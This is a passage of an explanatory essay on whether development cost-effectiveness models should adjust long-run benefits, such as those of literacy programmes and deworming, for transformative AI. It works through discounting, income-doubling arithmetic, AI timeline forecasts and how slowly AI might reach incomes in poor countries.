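# How cost-effectiveness models of development programmes should handle transformative AI

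## What a development cost-effectiveness model counts, and over how many years

A cost-effectiveness model calculates how much benefit a programme produces per dollar. Charities, foundations and governments cannot pay for everything, so they use such models to compare programmes as different as mosquito nets and reading lessons. GiveWell's *How we work, #1* (2023) illustrates why this matters with an example in which one programme saves a life for $5,000 and another needs $50,000. A donor who picks the cheaper one does ten times as much good. GiveWell is an American non-profit that researches charities and directs donors' money to them. It publishes its models, so outsiders can check and dispute them.

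Many development programmes pay off slowly. A child who learns to read at eight earns nothing from it for about a decade, then earns a little more each year than they otherwise would for the rest of their working life. To value the lessons, an analyst has to add up benefits over 40 or 50 years, which requires a forecast of the economy over that period. Analysts usually assume, without saying so, that good readers will out-earn poor readers in the 2060s by about as much as they do now. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did, could make that assumption badly wrong. The analyst still has to estimate the benefits, even though they might vanish, shrink or grow.

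### The parts of a model

A cost-effectiveness model first counts the cost of reaching one person, which can include costs that the programme causes outside its own budget. *Improving Learning in Low- and Lower-Middle-Income Countries* (Angrist, Aurino and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of free bicycles for schoolgirls in Rajasthan. The extra schooling, plus the value of what the girls would otherwise have done with their time, cost 2.3 times as much as the bicycles.

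Models usually calculate the size of an effect by combining several estimates. Angrist and colleagues model an eight-year-old who gets one year of "structured pedagogy", a package of textbooks, lesson plans and teacher coaching that costs $7.75 per pupil. They assume that the package raises test scores by 0.13 standard deviations (a unit that lets researchers compare results from different tests) and that an increase of one standard deviation raises income by 20%. Together, these assumptions imply that the pupil earns 2.6% more every year from age 18 to 64. Any of these estimates can be weak. A result from Kenya may not hold in Malawi, and the link between test scores and earnings is a correlation that no long-running experiment has confirmed.

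Analysts also have to estimate what would happen without the programme, because its benefit is the difference between that future, called the counterfactual, and the future with the programme. The counterfactual includes whether the government or another donor would have paid for the lessons anyway, and what the world will be like as the child grows up. In *Reference Case Guidelines for Benefit-Cost Analysis in Global Health and Development*, Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues (2019) tell analysts to compare each policy with a "no action" baseline, and to make that baseline a prediction that includes expected changes in the population and the economy. An analyst who assumes the economy will stay as it is today is also making a prediction, and probably a poor one.

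Once the analyst has a cost, an effect and a counterfactual, they can write out the benefit stream, which is a list of the programme's benefits by year. Robinson, Hammitt and Wong (2024), in *Guidelines for Consistent and Comparable Economic Evaluation to Support Prioritization*, ask for a chart of this list before any further adjustment, so that decision-makers can see when the benefits fall. The chart is useful here because how wrong AI could make a model's estimate depends almost entirely on which years the benefits fall in.

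The time horizon is the last year whose benefits the model counts. Robinson, Hammitt and Wong distinguish how long a policy runs from how long it affects each person it reaches. They think modelling 10 to 20 years of a policy is enough in many cases, but for each of those years they have analysts count the lifetime consequences for the people reached, which can include a 40-year stream of earnings. A reading programme can last a single year and still have benefits half a century later. In the structured-pedagogy model, the last benefit arrives 56 years after the lessons.

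The model also applies a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which later benefits are worth less. At a rate *r*, a benefit in year *t* is worth 1/(1 + *r*)^*t* as much as the same benefit today. The standard reasons for discounting are that money available now can earn a return and that people generally prefer to have good things sooner. Sources use different rates. The 2019 guidelines call for tests at 3% and at twice the country's expected growth in income per head. The 2024 draft uses 5%, alongside a local rate of 1% plus 1.4 times expected growth, which comes to 5.2% in a country growing at 3%. Angrist and colleagues use 8%, and GiveWell uses 4%.

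Finally, the analyst adds up the discounted benefits and divides the total by the cost. Some analysts express the result as dollars of benefit per dollar spent. GiveWell expresses it as a multiple of a benchmark, which requires a unit of benefit other than the dollar.

### Counting in income doublings

An extra dollar matters far more to a poor person than to a rich one. Models usually account for this by assuming logarithmic utility, which means that a person's wellbeing rises with the logarithm of their income. Each doubling of income then counts the same, whether it takes someone from $300 a year to $600 or from $30,000 to $60,000.

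Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, gives an example of how much a recipient's income matters. Average income in the United States was about $34,000 a year at the time, while people who received cash from the charity GiveDirectly lived on about $290. So $34,000 could double one American's income for a year or, after overheads of about 10%, the incomes of about 106 GiveDirectly recipients. If all doublings count equally, the money does roughly a hundred times as much good when it goes to the GiveDirectly recipients.

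The mathematics is short. Suppose a programme raises someone's income from *y* to *y*(1 + *g*). The gain in wellbeing is

ln(*y*(1 + *g*)) − ln(*y*) = ln(1 + *g*)

and the starting income *y* has dropped out. A doubling is worth ln 2, or 0.693, so dividing by that figure turns any percentage gain into income doublings, where one income doubling is the value of doubling one person's income for one year. A 1% gain that lasts a year is worth 0.00995/0.693 = 0.01436 doublings. About 70 such years make one doubling.

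Because *y* drops out, income growth alone doesn't change the value the model gives to a percentage gain. If AI raises incomes in a poor country tenfold and reading still adds 1% to earnings, the reading lessons are worth exactly as much in the model as before. A fixed sum does lose value as incomes grow. An extra $8 a year is 1% of an $800 income but only 0.1% of an $8,000 one, so its value falls by about nine tenths. For schooling, we therefore need to find out whether AI would change the percentage gain.

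Logarithmic utility is a disputed convention. Open Philanthropy grants that there are credible arguments both that it gives too much weight to income at the high end and that it gives too little. Ligon and Woolley (2022), in *GiveWell’s Moral Weights Underweight the Value of Transfers to the Poor*, object that GiveWell builds the logarithm into its results simply by choosing doublings as its unit. Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises entrepreneurs on giving, argues that a doubling should count equally at all times and places, and criticises GiveWell for marking down later doublings partly because the recipients will be richer by then. The adjustments in dispute are normally modest. They become larger if AI makes people much richer, because anyone who thinks that the value of extra money falls faster than the logarithm implies must also think that adding 1% to a huge income is worth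 less than adding 1% to an income today.

GiveWell's unit is the doubling of one person's consumption for one year, which is close enough to doubling their income if they spend nearly all they earn. GiveWell converts other outcomes into the same unit. GiveWell (2025) assigns 134 units to saving the life of a five-year-old and 2.3 to preventing the loss of a year of healthy life to disability, though GiveWell considers its method of setting these weights unsatisfactory. Its benchmark, in the version GiveWell (2026) describes, is the cost of doubling consumption for someone at a poverty line of $2.15 a day (at 2017 purchasing power), which is roughly $330 per doubling, or about 0.003 units per dollar. Since May 2026, GiveWell has looked for programmes at least six times as cost-effective as this benchmark.

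### A literacy programme, worked through

Suppose a hypothetical literacy programme costs $10 per child. It has no effect on the child's income until year 8, and from then until the end of year 47 the child's income is 1% higher than it would have been without the lessons. The discount rate is 4%.

GiveWell has long recommended deworming, the mass treatment of schoolchildren for parasitic worms, largely because treated children may earn more as adults. In GiveWell's model, as McGuire, Dupret and Plant of the Happier Lives Institute describe it, the income gains begin eight years after treatment and then stay constant for 40 years.

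The arithmetic runs as follows.

1. One year of the gain is worth ln(1.01)/ln 2 = 0.01436 income doublings.
2. Forty such years, with no discounting, would be worth 0.574 doublings.
3. Discounting shrinks each year by 1/1.04^*t*. The gain in year 8 counts for 73% of its face value and the gain in year 47 for 16%. Added up over all 40 years, these weights come to 15.0. (As a shortcut, 40 yearly payments at 4% are worth 19.79 one year before the first payment. Multiplying by 1/1.04^7, or 0.760, brings that back to the present.) So the whole stream is worth as much as 15.0 undiscounted years of the gain.
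4. 15.0 × 0.01436 = 0.22 income doublings per child.
5. $10/0.216, using the unrounded figure, gives about $46 per doubling.

By GiveWell's measure, that is about seven times the benchmark, slightly above the threshold of six. Losing a sixth of the value would bring it down to the threshold.

| Years after the lessons | Undiscounted years of the gain | Discounted years of the gain | Share of discounted value |
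|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 8–17 | 10 | 6.2 | 41% |
| 18–27 | 10 | 4.2 | 28% |
| 28–37 | 10 | 2.8 | 19% |
| 38–47 | 10 | 1.9 | 13% |
| Total | 40 | 15.0 | 100% |

Only 14% of the value arrives by the end of year 10, and half arrives after year 20. If the lessons take place in 2027, reading raises earnings from 2035 to 2074, and half of the programme's value comes from gains after 2047.

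A higher discount rate reduces the result's dependence on later years less than one might expect. At the 8% that Angrist and colleagues use, the programme looks much less cost-effective, at about $100 per doubling, but a third of its value still comes after year 20. The benefits take eight years to start, so few of them come early.

The assumption that the gain never fades also has a large effect on the result, and it was disputed before anyone brought up AI. The main evidence on deworming is a trial in Kenya, and GiveWell relies on follow-up surveys about 10, 15 and 20 years after treatment. The model extends the gain to year 47. McGuire and colleagues estimated that the measured gains shrank by around 12% a year across the surveys, and calculated that this would cut the total benefit by 60%. Alex Cohen of GiveWell agreed that the organisation had given too little weight to the decline,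 but replied that the calculation should start from a higher initial gain. McGuire accepted that as reasonable, and it reduces the cut in cost-effectiveness to between 10% and 30%.

With the same 12% decline, starting from a 1% gain in year 8, the benefits in the literacy example are worth 4.7 years of the gain instead of 15.0, and a doubling costs about $147. Only 11% of the remaining value comes after year 20. An analyst who assumes fast decay rather than lifelong gains will therefore find the programme less cost-effective, but will also have much less reason to care about the economy of the 2050s.

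If $10 worth of improved seed raises a farmer's income by 8.3% for two years and does nothing after that, the benefit, discounted at 4%, is worth 0.22 income doublings. The seed programme therefore costs about $46 per doubling, the same as the literacy programme. But if something upends the economy in year 15, the farmer has already had the whole benefit of the seed, while two thirds of the value of the literacy programme is still to come.

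### AGI and transformative AI

Forecasts about AI tend to concern one of two things, which a model needs to keep separate. The first is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people can. Definitions vary in the details. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and scores AI systems from 0% to 100% on the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that a definition like this isn't general, since it seems to leave out physical tasks such as moving around. This omission matters to an analyst of development programmes because AGI could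 exist and still be unable to do the jobs of people who live by planting, carrying and building.

Karnofsky, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), defined transformative AI by its consequences, as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, later wrote that most people who encountered this definition imagined too small a change. He charted six measures of human wellbeing and empowerment across recorded history. The change after the industrial revolution is far larger than any other on the chart, including those from the Black Death and both world wars. People who talk about a "fourth industrial revolution" usually mean something much milder.

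*Transformative AI*, a reference entry on the discussion site LessWrong, defines AGI by what a system can do and transformative AI by its effects on humanity. Either could come without the other. A system with large gaps in its abilities might still transform the economy if the things it did well were important enough. AGI might also exist for years before it transformed the economy, while firms reorganise, power stations are built and regulators decide what to allow. The wage a literate adult can earn in rural Malawi depends on the effects and on how long they take to get there, so an analyst cannot estimate that wage for 2030 from a forecast of AGI by 2030 alone.

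## Whether AI belongs in the model, and which programmes it affects

AI can change four things in a cost-effectiveness model: the programme's cost and what would happen without it, the size of its effect, the value of its later benefits, and whether the people it reaches live to receive those benefits. An analyst should treat these separately because they require different evidence and some matter even if AGI never arrives.

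### Four places where AI can enter

AI may lower a programme's cost, for instance by making lesson plans cheaper to write and translate. It may also make the programme unnecessary. Suppose a free AI tutor on a parent's phone would have taught a fifth of the literacy programme's pupils to read by the age of twelve anyway. The lessons then add nothing to those pupils' earnings, and the cost per income doubling rises from $46 to $58. An ordinary chatbot that works well in Chichewa could do this without transforming any economy. The economist Tyler Cowen, writing in the Taipei Times (2024), thought a decent AI system in a Kenyan school could translate and answer questions. But he expected long delays in very poor countries, since a country that can't always afford clean water will struggle to afford advanced AI.

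AI can also change how much a programme achieves while it runs. A nurse with a good AI diagnostic tool may detect more tuberculosis, and a teacher with a good AI app may raise test scores by more. *AI for Health* (Emerson, Kudymowa and colleagues, late 2025) reviewed 258 organisations that use AI in health care, identified six ways AI could improve health, and built cost-effectiveness models. Analysts can treat this kind of change much as they would a better drug, by looking for trials and making a cautious guess until there are some.

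Transformative AI matters mainly because it could change the value of later benefits. In the literacy model, a former pupil still earns 1% more in 2060 because of the lessons. That gain may be zero if machines do all the work that needs reading by then, or more than 1% if people need to read to direct the machines. An analyst can express this as an after-arrival multiplier, which is the value of a year's benefit after transformative AI arrives divided by its value if transformative AI had not arrived. A multiplier of 0 means the benefit has vanished, 1 means it hasn't changed, and anything above 1 means it has grown.

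Finally, beneficiaries have to survive to benefit from a programme. *Do Short AI Timelines Make Other Cause Areas Useless?*, by the Worldview Investigation Team at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from AI within a century. Assuming such a catastrophe would kill everyone, this risk would reduce the literacy programme's expected value by about 2% if it were spread evenly over the century, and by 10% if all of it fell before the pupils started work. AI could also increase the programme's value by lengthening lives through better medicine.

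### Which programmes AI affects most

| Programme | When the benefits arrive | Where AI matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Mostly soon after the payment | Hardly anywhere |
| Bed nets | Protection within about three years, then the rest of a saved life | Survival, and the value of a saved life |
| Vaccines | Protection in childhood or decades later, depending on the disease | As for nets, plus future treatments |
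| Deworming | Years 8 to 47 in GiveWell's model | Value of later earnings |
| Schooling | The whole of a working life | Counterfactual, effect size and value of later earnings |
| Policy reform | For as long as the analyst assumes the reform matters | Counterfactual, and how long the reform lasts |

Cash is the easiest case. People who receive $1,000 with no strings attached spend it mostly on food and home improvements, according to GiveWell's *Expanding Our Search for Cost-Effective Ways to Reduce Poverty*. They get most of the benefit long before AI could change its value. GiveWell also cites new studies in which infant mortality fell in households that received the money, a benefit that lasts much longer.

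The benefits of a bed net can last decades longer than the net. A child who survives because of one in 2028 could still be alive in the 2090s, and GiveWell's models also credit health programmes with income gains, as Coefficient Giving notes in comparing its own methods with GiveWell's. A bed net model therefore depends partly on later incomes, as a deworming model does, though to a lesser extent. The nets themselves are short-lived. Campaigns typically hand them out every three years, and Alex Cohen of GiveWell said in *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), a GiveWell webinar about past grants, that coverage is already "pretty low" by the second or third year. A reader of the Worldview Investigation Team's essay therefore argued that AI shouldn't affect anyone's willingness to fund nets unless it upends things within about four years, but this leaves out the benefits that come after the nets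 wear out.

A measles vaccine mostly prevents deaths in early childhood, but the HPV vaccine prevents cancers that would appear decades later, when AI might have produced a good treatment for them.

Deworming and schooling both produce benefits by raising adult earnings, so analysts of either have to ask what a healthier or better-educated childhood will be worth in the labour market of the 2050s. Analysts of schooling also have to ask whether the child would have learned without the programme, because a chatbot can teach a child to read but can't treat a worm infection.

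Even before analysts consider AI, their estimates for policy reform depend heavily on how long they assume its effects will last. Coefficient Giving says it has to make judgement calls about this when it assesses policy grants. If an analyst assumes that a ban on lead paint would have passed ten years later without the grant, the model counts only the children protected in those ten years, though their gains may last a lifetime. AI might also change how long reforms survive. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) argues that AI could help governments that already work reasonably well to collect taxes and catch fraud, and could help repressive ones to watch their citizens.

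Cowen suggests another way to sort programmes, by whether the harm they address is reversible. If AI makes the future longer and better, preventing permanent harm to children, such as lead poisoning, becomes more valuable. Reversible problems become less urgent, because something that costs $10 billion to fix today might cost $5 billion in ten years. This rule is useful, but it leaves out the harm people suffer during those ten years.

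### Arguments for leaving AI out

An analyst may leave AI out of the model because transformative AI seems too unlikely to matter. Half of the literacy programme's value comes after 2047, so a 5% chance that AI wipes out every gain after that date reduces the programme's value by about 2.5%, which is too little to justify a week of modelling. The chance would have to be roughly one in three to bring the programme down from seven times GiveWell's benchmark to the threshold of six, or a little under one in five if the gains would vanish after 2037 instead. An analyst who puts the probability at a few percent can therefore reasonably leave AI out, but that probability is a forecast, and they should be able to defend it.

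A better version of this argument is that an adjustment of 10% or 20% is hardly worth making when the other errors in these models are much larger. GiveWell predicted that a $17 million grant to New Incentives, which pays caregivers in northern Nigeria small sums to have their children vaccinated, would avert about 4,000 deaths, and it now thinks the grant averted about 8,000. It also funded chlorine dispensers for drinking water, and only about a third as many people used them as it had expected. But those mistakes went in opposite directions, so across many grants they partly offset each other. A mistake about AI would affect all the programmes with late benefits at once, and probably in the same direction for most of them, so funding more of them wouldn't average it out.

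The argument that AI's effects are too unpredictable to model is harder to dismiss. The Worldview Investigation Team points out that if you have no idea how AI will affect your cause, the good and bad possibilities can cancel, which leaves your current plan as the best bet. But if there is an even chance that AI wipes out a programme's later benefits, those benefits have to double in the other half of cases for the average to stay the same. Someone might believe that about reading and wages, but it doesn't follow from having no idea what AI will do.

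Any version of the model assumes something about AI. A spreadsheet with no row for it still counts the full 1% gain in 2060, which gives the same result as setting the chance of transformative AI to zero or the after-arrival multiplier to exactly 1. Either value might be defensible, but it's better to choose it deliberately.

Uncertainty about AI doesn't by itself lower a slow programme's expected benefits, so it shouldn't count against the programme for a funder who cares only about those benefits, though it might for one who dislikes risk. *Should Recent AI Progress Change the Plans of People Working on Global Health…*, a forum post, argues instead that anyone working on deworming should be especially unsure of their impact in a world with advanced AI, and so more pessimistic about it. A better reason for some pessimism is that funders chose these programmes because they suit the world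 as it is, and a programme chosen for one set of conditions will usually do worse under another.

Analysts use these models to compare programmes, and the adjustment for AI cancels out of a comparison only if it reduces both programmes' benefits by the same share. This is true of literacy and deworming, as long as AI affects both kinds of earnings gain in the same way, because the gains have the same timing and any date at which they vanish takes the same share from each. It is not true of literacy and improved seed. Both cost about $46 per doubling without AI, but an even chance that AI ends the reading gains after year 15 raises the cost of the literacy programme to $69 and leaves the seed at $46. The adjustment also matters when a funder compares programmes with a fixed bar. GiveWell's benchmark is the cost of raising poor people's consumption now, so if AI cuts the value of all slow programmes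 equally, their ranking stays the same but some of them drop below the threshold.

Another view is that anyone who expects AGI soon should fund AI safety instead. In a comment quoted in *Do Short AI Timelines Demand Short Giving Timelines?*, Jackson Wagner wrote that a funder who responds to imminent AGI by rushing money into fast-acting welfare programmes "almost seems like parody". Wagner explained in February 2025 that the remark was about very large donors, and that it is admirable for any individual to give to effective global health charities.

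The Worldview Investigation Team separates two claims. AI might undercut a programme by making it achieve less, or outweigh it by offering a better use of the money. Only undercutting belongs in the programme's cost-effectiveness model. One critic of the team's essay replied that if AI work is nearly always more important, it hardly matters how far AI undercuts everything else. That is a fair point for a donor who can give to anything and is already sure that AI work is more important. But many funders have money set aside for global health and still have to choose between bed nets and reading lessons. A donor who isn't sure also needs a decent estimate of what the reading lessons achieve to compare them with AI work.

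### What evaluators and funders say they do

Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders in the field, has been the most explicit about this. In *Coefficient Giving RFP*, a call for proposals posted on 19 June, Mousa (2026) wrote that global health philanthropy "has historically assumed relative continuity with the past". Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* says that the "vast majority" of its own work on health, science and growth isn't focused on the possibility of transformative AI. It offers $10–30 million for projects that focus on that possibility and consider several possible futures. One suggested project is research on how cost-effectiveness analyses should change, perhaps by giving health a very different weight relative to income.

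In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (23 July 2026), Coefficient Giving named the rapid advance of AI as a "secondary factor" in its decision to spend faster, behind its expectation that donors will give more in future. It thinks safe transformative AI could make the world much richer and reduce the need for this kind of giving, but calls the implications for its health and development portfolio "more nuanced".

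GiveWell talks about AI mostly as a research tool. When a viewer asked about it at the webinar on 9 June 2026, Cohen described using it to fetch survey data and look for flaws in GiveWell's models. In a podcast recorded on 21 August, GiveWell reported that AI was catching errors in those models, with human oversight, but had been less successful at criticising the research. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), published in July, attributes the growth in its grants to a larger and more experienced team, bigger grants, cuts in foreign aid and a lower threshold. It doesn't mention AI as a reason.

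GiveWell's 4% discount rate includes 1.4 percentage points for major changes that might disrupt a programme's benefits, which is the closest its model comes to an AI adjustment. *GiveWell Should Use Shorter TAI Timelines*, a 2022 forum post, argued that this allowance was too low given AI forecasts at the time. GiveWell doesn't appear to have published a view in 2025 or 2026 on whether AI will change the value of its programmes' later benefits.

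Founders Pledge, Ambitious Impact (which helps start new charities), Giving What We Can (which encourages people to pledge part of their income) and the large aid agencies don't appear to have published one either. Some of the field is moving towards slower programmes. Founders Pledge launched a Catalytic Impact Fund in 2025 to look for small investments with "sustained outsized returns", and the Center for Global Development, a think tank, has urged donors to build health systems that save lives for decades. Both could be good ideas, but they make the question of AI more important.

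In a 2022 discussion, *Are AGI Timelines Ignored in EA Work on Other Cause Areas?*, an employee of the Against Malaria Foundation, speaking personally, wrote that AGI timelines didn't matter to their daily work of making net distributions more efficient. By contrast, OscarD, a grantmaker at an AI safety funder, has suggested redoing GiveWell's analyses to include transformative AI, and expects this would make saving lives look a lot better and deworming much worse.

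### When modelling AI is worth the effort

An analyst can find out in a few minutes whether AI could change a decision. Choose a date by which AI might have transformed the beneficiaries' economy. Let *S* be the share of the programme's discounted value that comes after that date, *p* the probability that the change has happened by then, and *m* the after-arrival multiplier. Ignoring any change before that date, the programme loses roughly

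*p* × *S* × (1 − *m*)

of its value. If *m* is above 1, the result is negative and the programme gains. The analyst then compares this figure with the change that would reverse the decision.

Analysts can save time by starting with the harshest case, in which the change is certain and the later benefits vanish. The seed programme has no benefits after year 2, so *S* is zero and the analyst can stop there. A programme with the same timing as the literacy lessons, but 15 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's benchmark, would still be at 7.5 times the benchmark if it lost all its benefits after 2047. The analyst can stop there too, unless the change might come much sooner.

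The literacy programme is close enough to the threshold for AI to affect the decision. With a 40% chance of transformation by 2047 and a multiplier of 0, it loses 20% of its value and falls to 5.7 times the benchmark, below the threshold. With a multiplier of 0.5, it loses 10% and stays above the threshold, at 6.4. The decision depends on numbers that the analyst hasn't yet tried to estimate, so modelling AI is worth the effort. It is also worth the effort for programmes just below the threshold, since one that scores 5.5 with the same timing would pass if the multiplier were 1.5.

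The formula leaves out the counterfactual, so analysts should separately check whether a cheap AI product could give the same people the same thing before the programme's benefits begin. For a reading programme, they should check this even if they think AGI is a century away.

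## How soon AI might change incomes in poor countries

The formula for checking whether AI could change a decision uses *p*, the probability that AI has transformed the beneficiaries' economy by a given date. Forecasters mostly predict when AI will reach some level of ability instead. To estimate *p* from their forecasts, an analyst has to turn a forecast into a probability for each year, then allow for the time AI takes to affect incomes in a poor country.

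### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Some of the shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. At roughly that point, an AI company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which would let it automate all white-collar work. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The group is calling for a pause, so the chances should be somewhat lower once a possible slowdown is included.

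Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR thinks the AI company Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI is speeding up the research, but METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a lot in a short time. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his expected date for an AI that companies would value more than all their human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had barely changed. Less than three months later, they learned of a speed-up that even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance. An analyst who builds a model around any of these dates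 should expect to revise it.

Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

Expert surveys give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of a panel in April and May. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events, also give an 80% chance,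 with a median date of 2047.

Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, uses its own definition of AGI, which includes robotics and is therefore harder to satisfy than a test of office work. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* objects that the definition is too easy in another way, because it doesn't require AI to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas. The site's AGI forecasters also seem to be unusually interested in AI. In 2022, 33 superforecasters using the same definition gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048.

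The more cautious forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, while AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, what they promised within six months took six to 18 months. These results are a decent reason to move the survey's dates earlier, especially as the panel answered before METR's estimate came out. They are weaker evidence about the 2050s, and they concern what AI can do rather than its effect on wages.

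### Turning a date into yearly probabilities

Suppose the arrival probability, meaning the chance that the change comes in a given year if it hasn't come before, is the same number *h* every year. The chance of getting through *N* years without the change is then (1 − *h*)^*N*. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance within *N* years, that must equal one half, so

*h* = 1 − 2^(−1/*N*)

A probability *q* of the change happening within *N* years is equivalent to a constant annual probability of 1 − (1 − *q*)^(1/*N*). A 50% chance within 18 years is therefore 3.8% a year, and a 50% chance within 5 years is 12.9% a year. Dividing 50% by 18 gives 2.8%, which is too low because each year's probability applies only if the change hasn't already happened. The superforecasters' 25% over the 26 years from 2022 to 2048 is equivalent to 1.1% a year.

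A constant yearly probability is easy to put in a spreadsheet, but it can badly misrepresent a short forecast. The middle of the AI Futures Project's range is a 50% chance of arrival before 2028. Counting from the end of 2026, that is 50% a year, which if it continued would make arrival 97% likely by the end of 2031. But if transformative AI has not arrived by the end of 2027, the reasoning behind the forecast was probably wrong, and the yearly probability should be lower from then on.

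A survival curve allows for this by giving the probability, for each future year, that the change still hasn't happened. The expert survey provides enough points to draw one. Its dates apply only if AGI arrives this century, so the analyst multiplies each probability by 0.8, the chance that it does. The results are a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2099. These figures are approximate because they combine the median answers to two questions. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% around 2057, later than the headline date of 2050.

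The second curve in the table below is for an analyst who thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI Futures Project is broadly right, and who otherwise trusts the survey. The analyst takes "broadly right" to mean that AGI arrives in one of the years from 2027 to 2031, each equally likely.

| By the end of | Survey: chance of no AGI yet | Survey: average yearly probability since previous row | Even mix: chance of no AGI yet | Even mix: average yearly probability since previous row |
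|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 92% | 1.7% | 46% | 14.4% |
| 2039 | 80% | 1.7% | 40% | 1.7% |
| 2050 | 60% | 2.6% | 30% | 2.6% |
| 2065 | 40% | 2.7% | 20% | 2.7% |
| 2099 | 20% | 2.0% | 10% | 2.0% |

(The first row counts from the end of 2026.)

The mixed curve gives slightly better than even odds of AGI within five years. A constant 12.9% chance each year is an adequate substitute up to 2031, but by 2050 it leaves only a 4% chance that AGI hasn't arrived, compared with 30% under the mixed curve. This difference is large for a reading programme whose pupils work until 2074, and it comes entirely from what the analyst assumes about the years after the median.

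Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave, on average, a 35% chance that AI will be at least as important by 2040 as agriculture was, although their other answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by then. They may think that AI can transform the world without meeting the survey's demanding definition of AGI, or they may not have compared their two answers.

### From AGI to a wage in rural Malawi

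If a company in California releases AGI, a woman in rural Malawi who grows maize and does casual work on other people's farms will earn the same the next day. Her income will change only if firms use AGI to make something cheaper or better, such as seed, fertiliser or a loan, and it reaches her village at a price she can pay, or if someone stops buying what her family sells. The diffusion lag is the time between AGI's release and the change in her income.

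Economists expect even the American economy to respond slowly. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, they gave a 61% chance that AI in 2030 will at least be able to finish coding tasks that take a person five days and run laboratories with little supervision. Their median growth forecast was still only 2.5% a year. The working paper of the same title compares this with 2.0% and 1.7% in typical medium-run and long-run forecasts.

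The economists also gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI can run a company as well as a competent chief executive and robots do nearly all factory work faster than people. Even in that scenario, their median forecast was growth of 3.5% a year, enough to make the economy 25% larger by 2050 than they otherwise expect. I find it hard to believe that an economy full of such machines would grow only about as fast as America did in the 1990s. The economists were unsure too, and their 80% range for growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%. But their reasons for expecting delay are sensible. Electricity, cars and personal computers were widely used for decades before they raised productivity much, and power plants and data centres take years to build.

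Poor countries have usually waited longer than rich ones for new technologies. Thomas Edison opened a commercial power station in New York in 1882, and most people in Malawi still have no electricity at home. Mobile phones spread much faster. The first commercial networks opened around 1980, and phones were rare in sub-Saharan Africa as late as 2000, but by the mid-2010s the region had roughly three subscriptions for every four people. Phone companies needed masts rather than a wire to every house, and people could buy handsets one at a time. AI that runs on a phone should spread more like phones than like electricity.

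People can use a technology for years without getting much richer. Millions of East Africans use M-Pesa, a service for sending money by phone. Rethink Priorities notes that it reduced poverty and helped families keep eating in bad months. The evidence that mobile money raised productivity across the economy is much weaker, because most people used their accounts to make payments and didn't build up capital.

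Health care gives some idea of how slowly institutions adopt AI. Kudymowa, in *What does AI progress mean for health systems*, asked what AI could do for clinics in low- and middle-income countries over the next two to five years. Most projects there are still small or at the pilot stage. AI can help when information is missing, as with late reports or lost referrals, but it can't replace the nurse who gives the injection. Poor data, weak digital infrastructure and regulation slow adoption, and recent aid cuts have removed many of the people who helped health ministries deal with these problems. AI can also move a bottleneck. If it finds twice as many tuberculosis patients but the clinic has no more drugs than before, the queue moves from diagnosis to treatment.

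Statistics on who makes AI are less useful for estimating how soon it might change incomes in poor countries, because a farmer can use a chatbot without a data centre in her own country. The United States and China have more than 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, and Africa produces less than 1% of AI research. Ownership affects who gets the profits more than it affects how soon incomes change.

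### What holds poor countries back

The lag also depends on why a country is poor. Between February and May 2026, Rethink Priorities studied AI and development using three views from development economics, which suggest very different lags.

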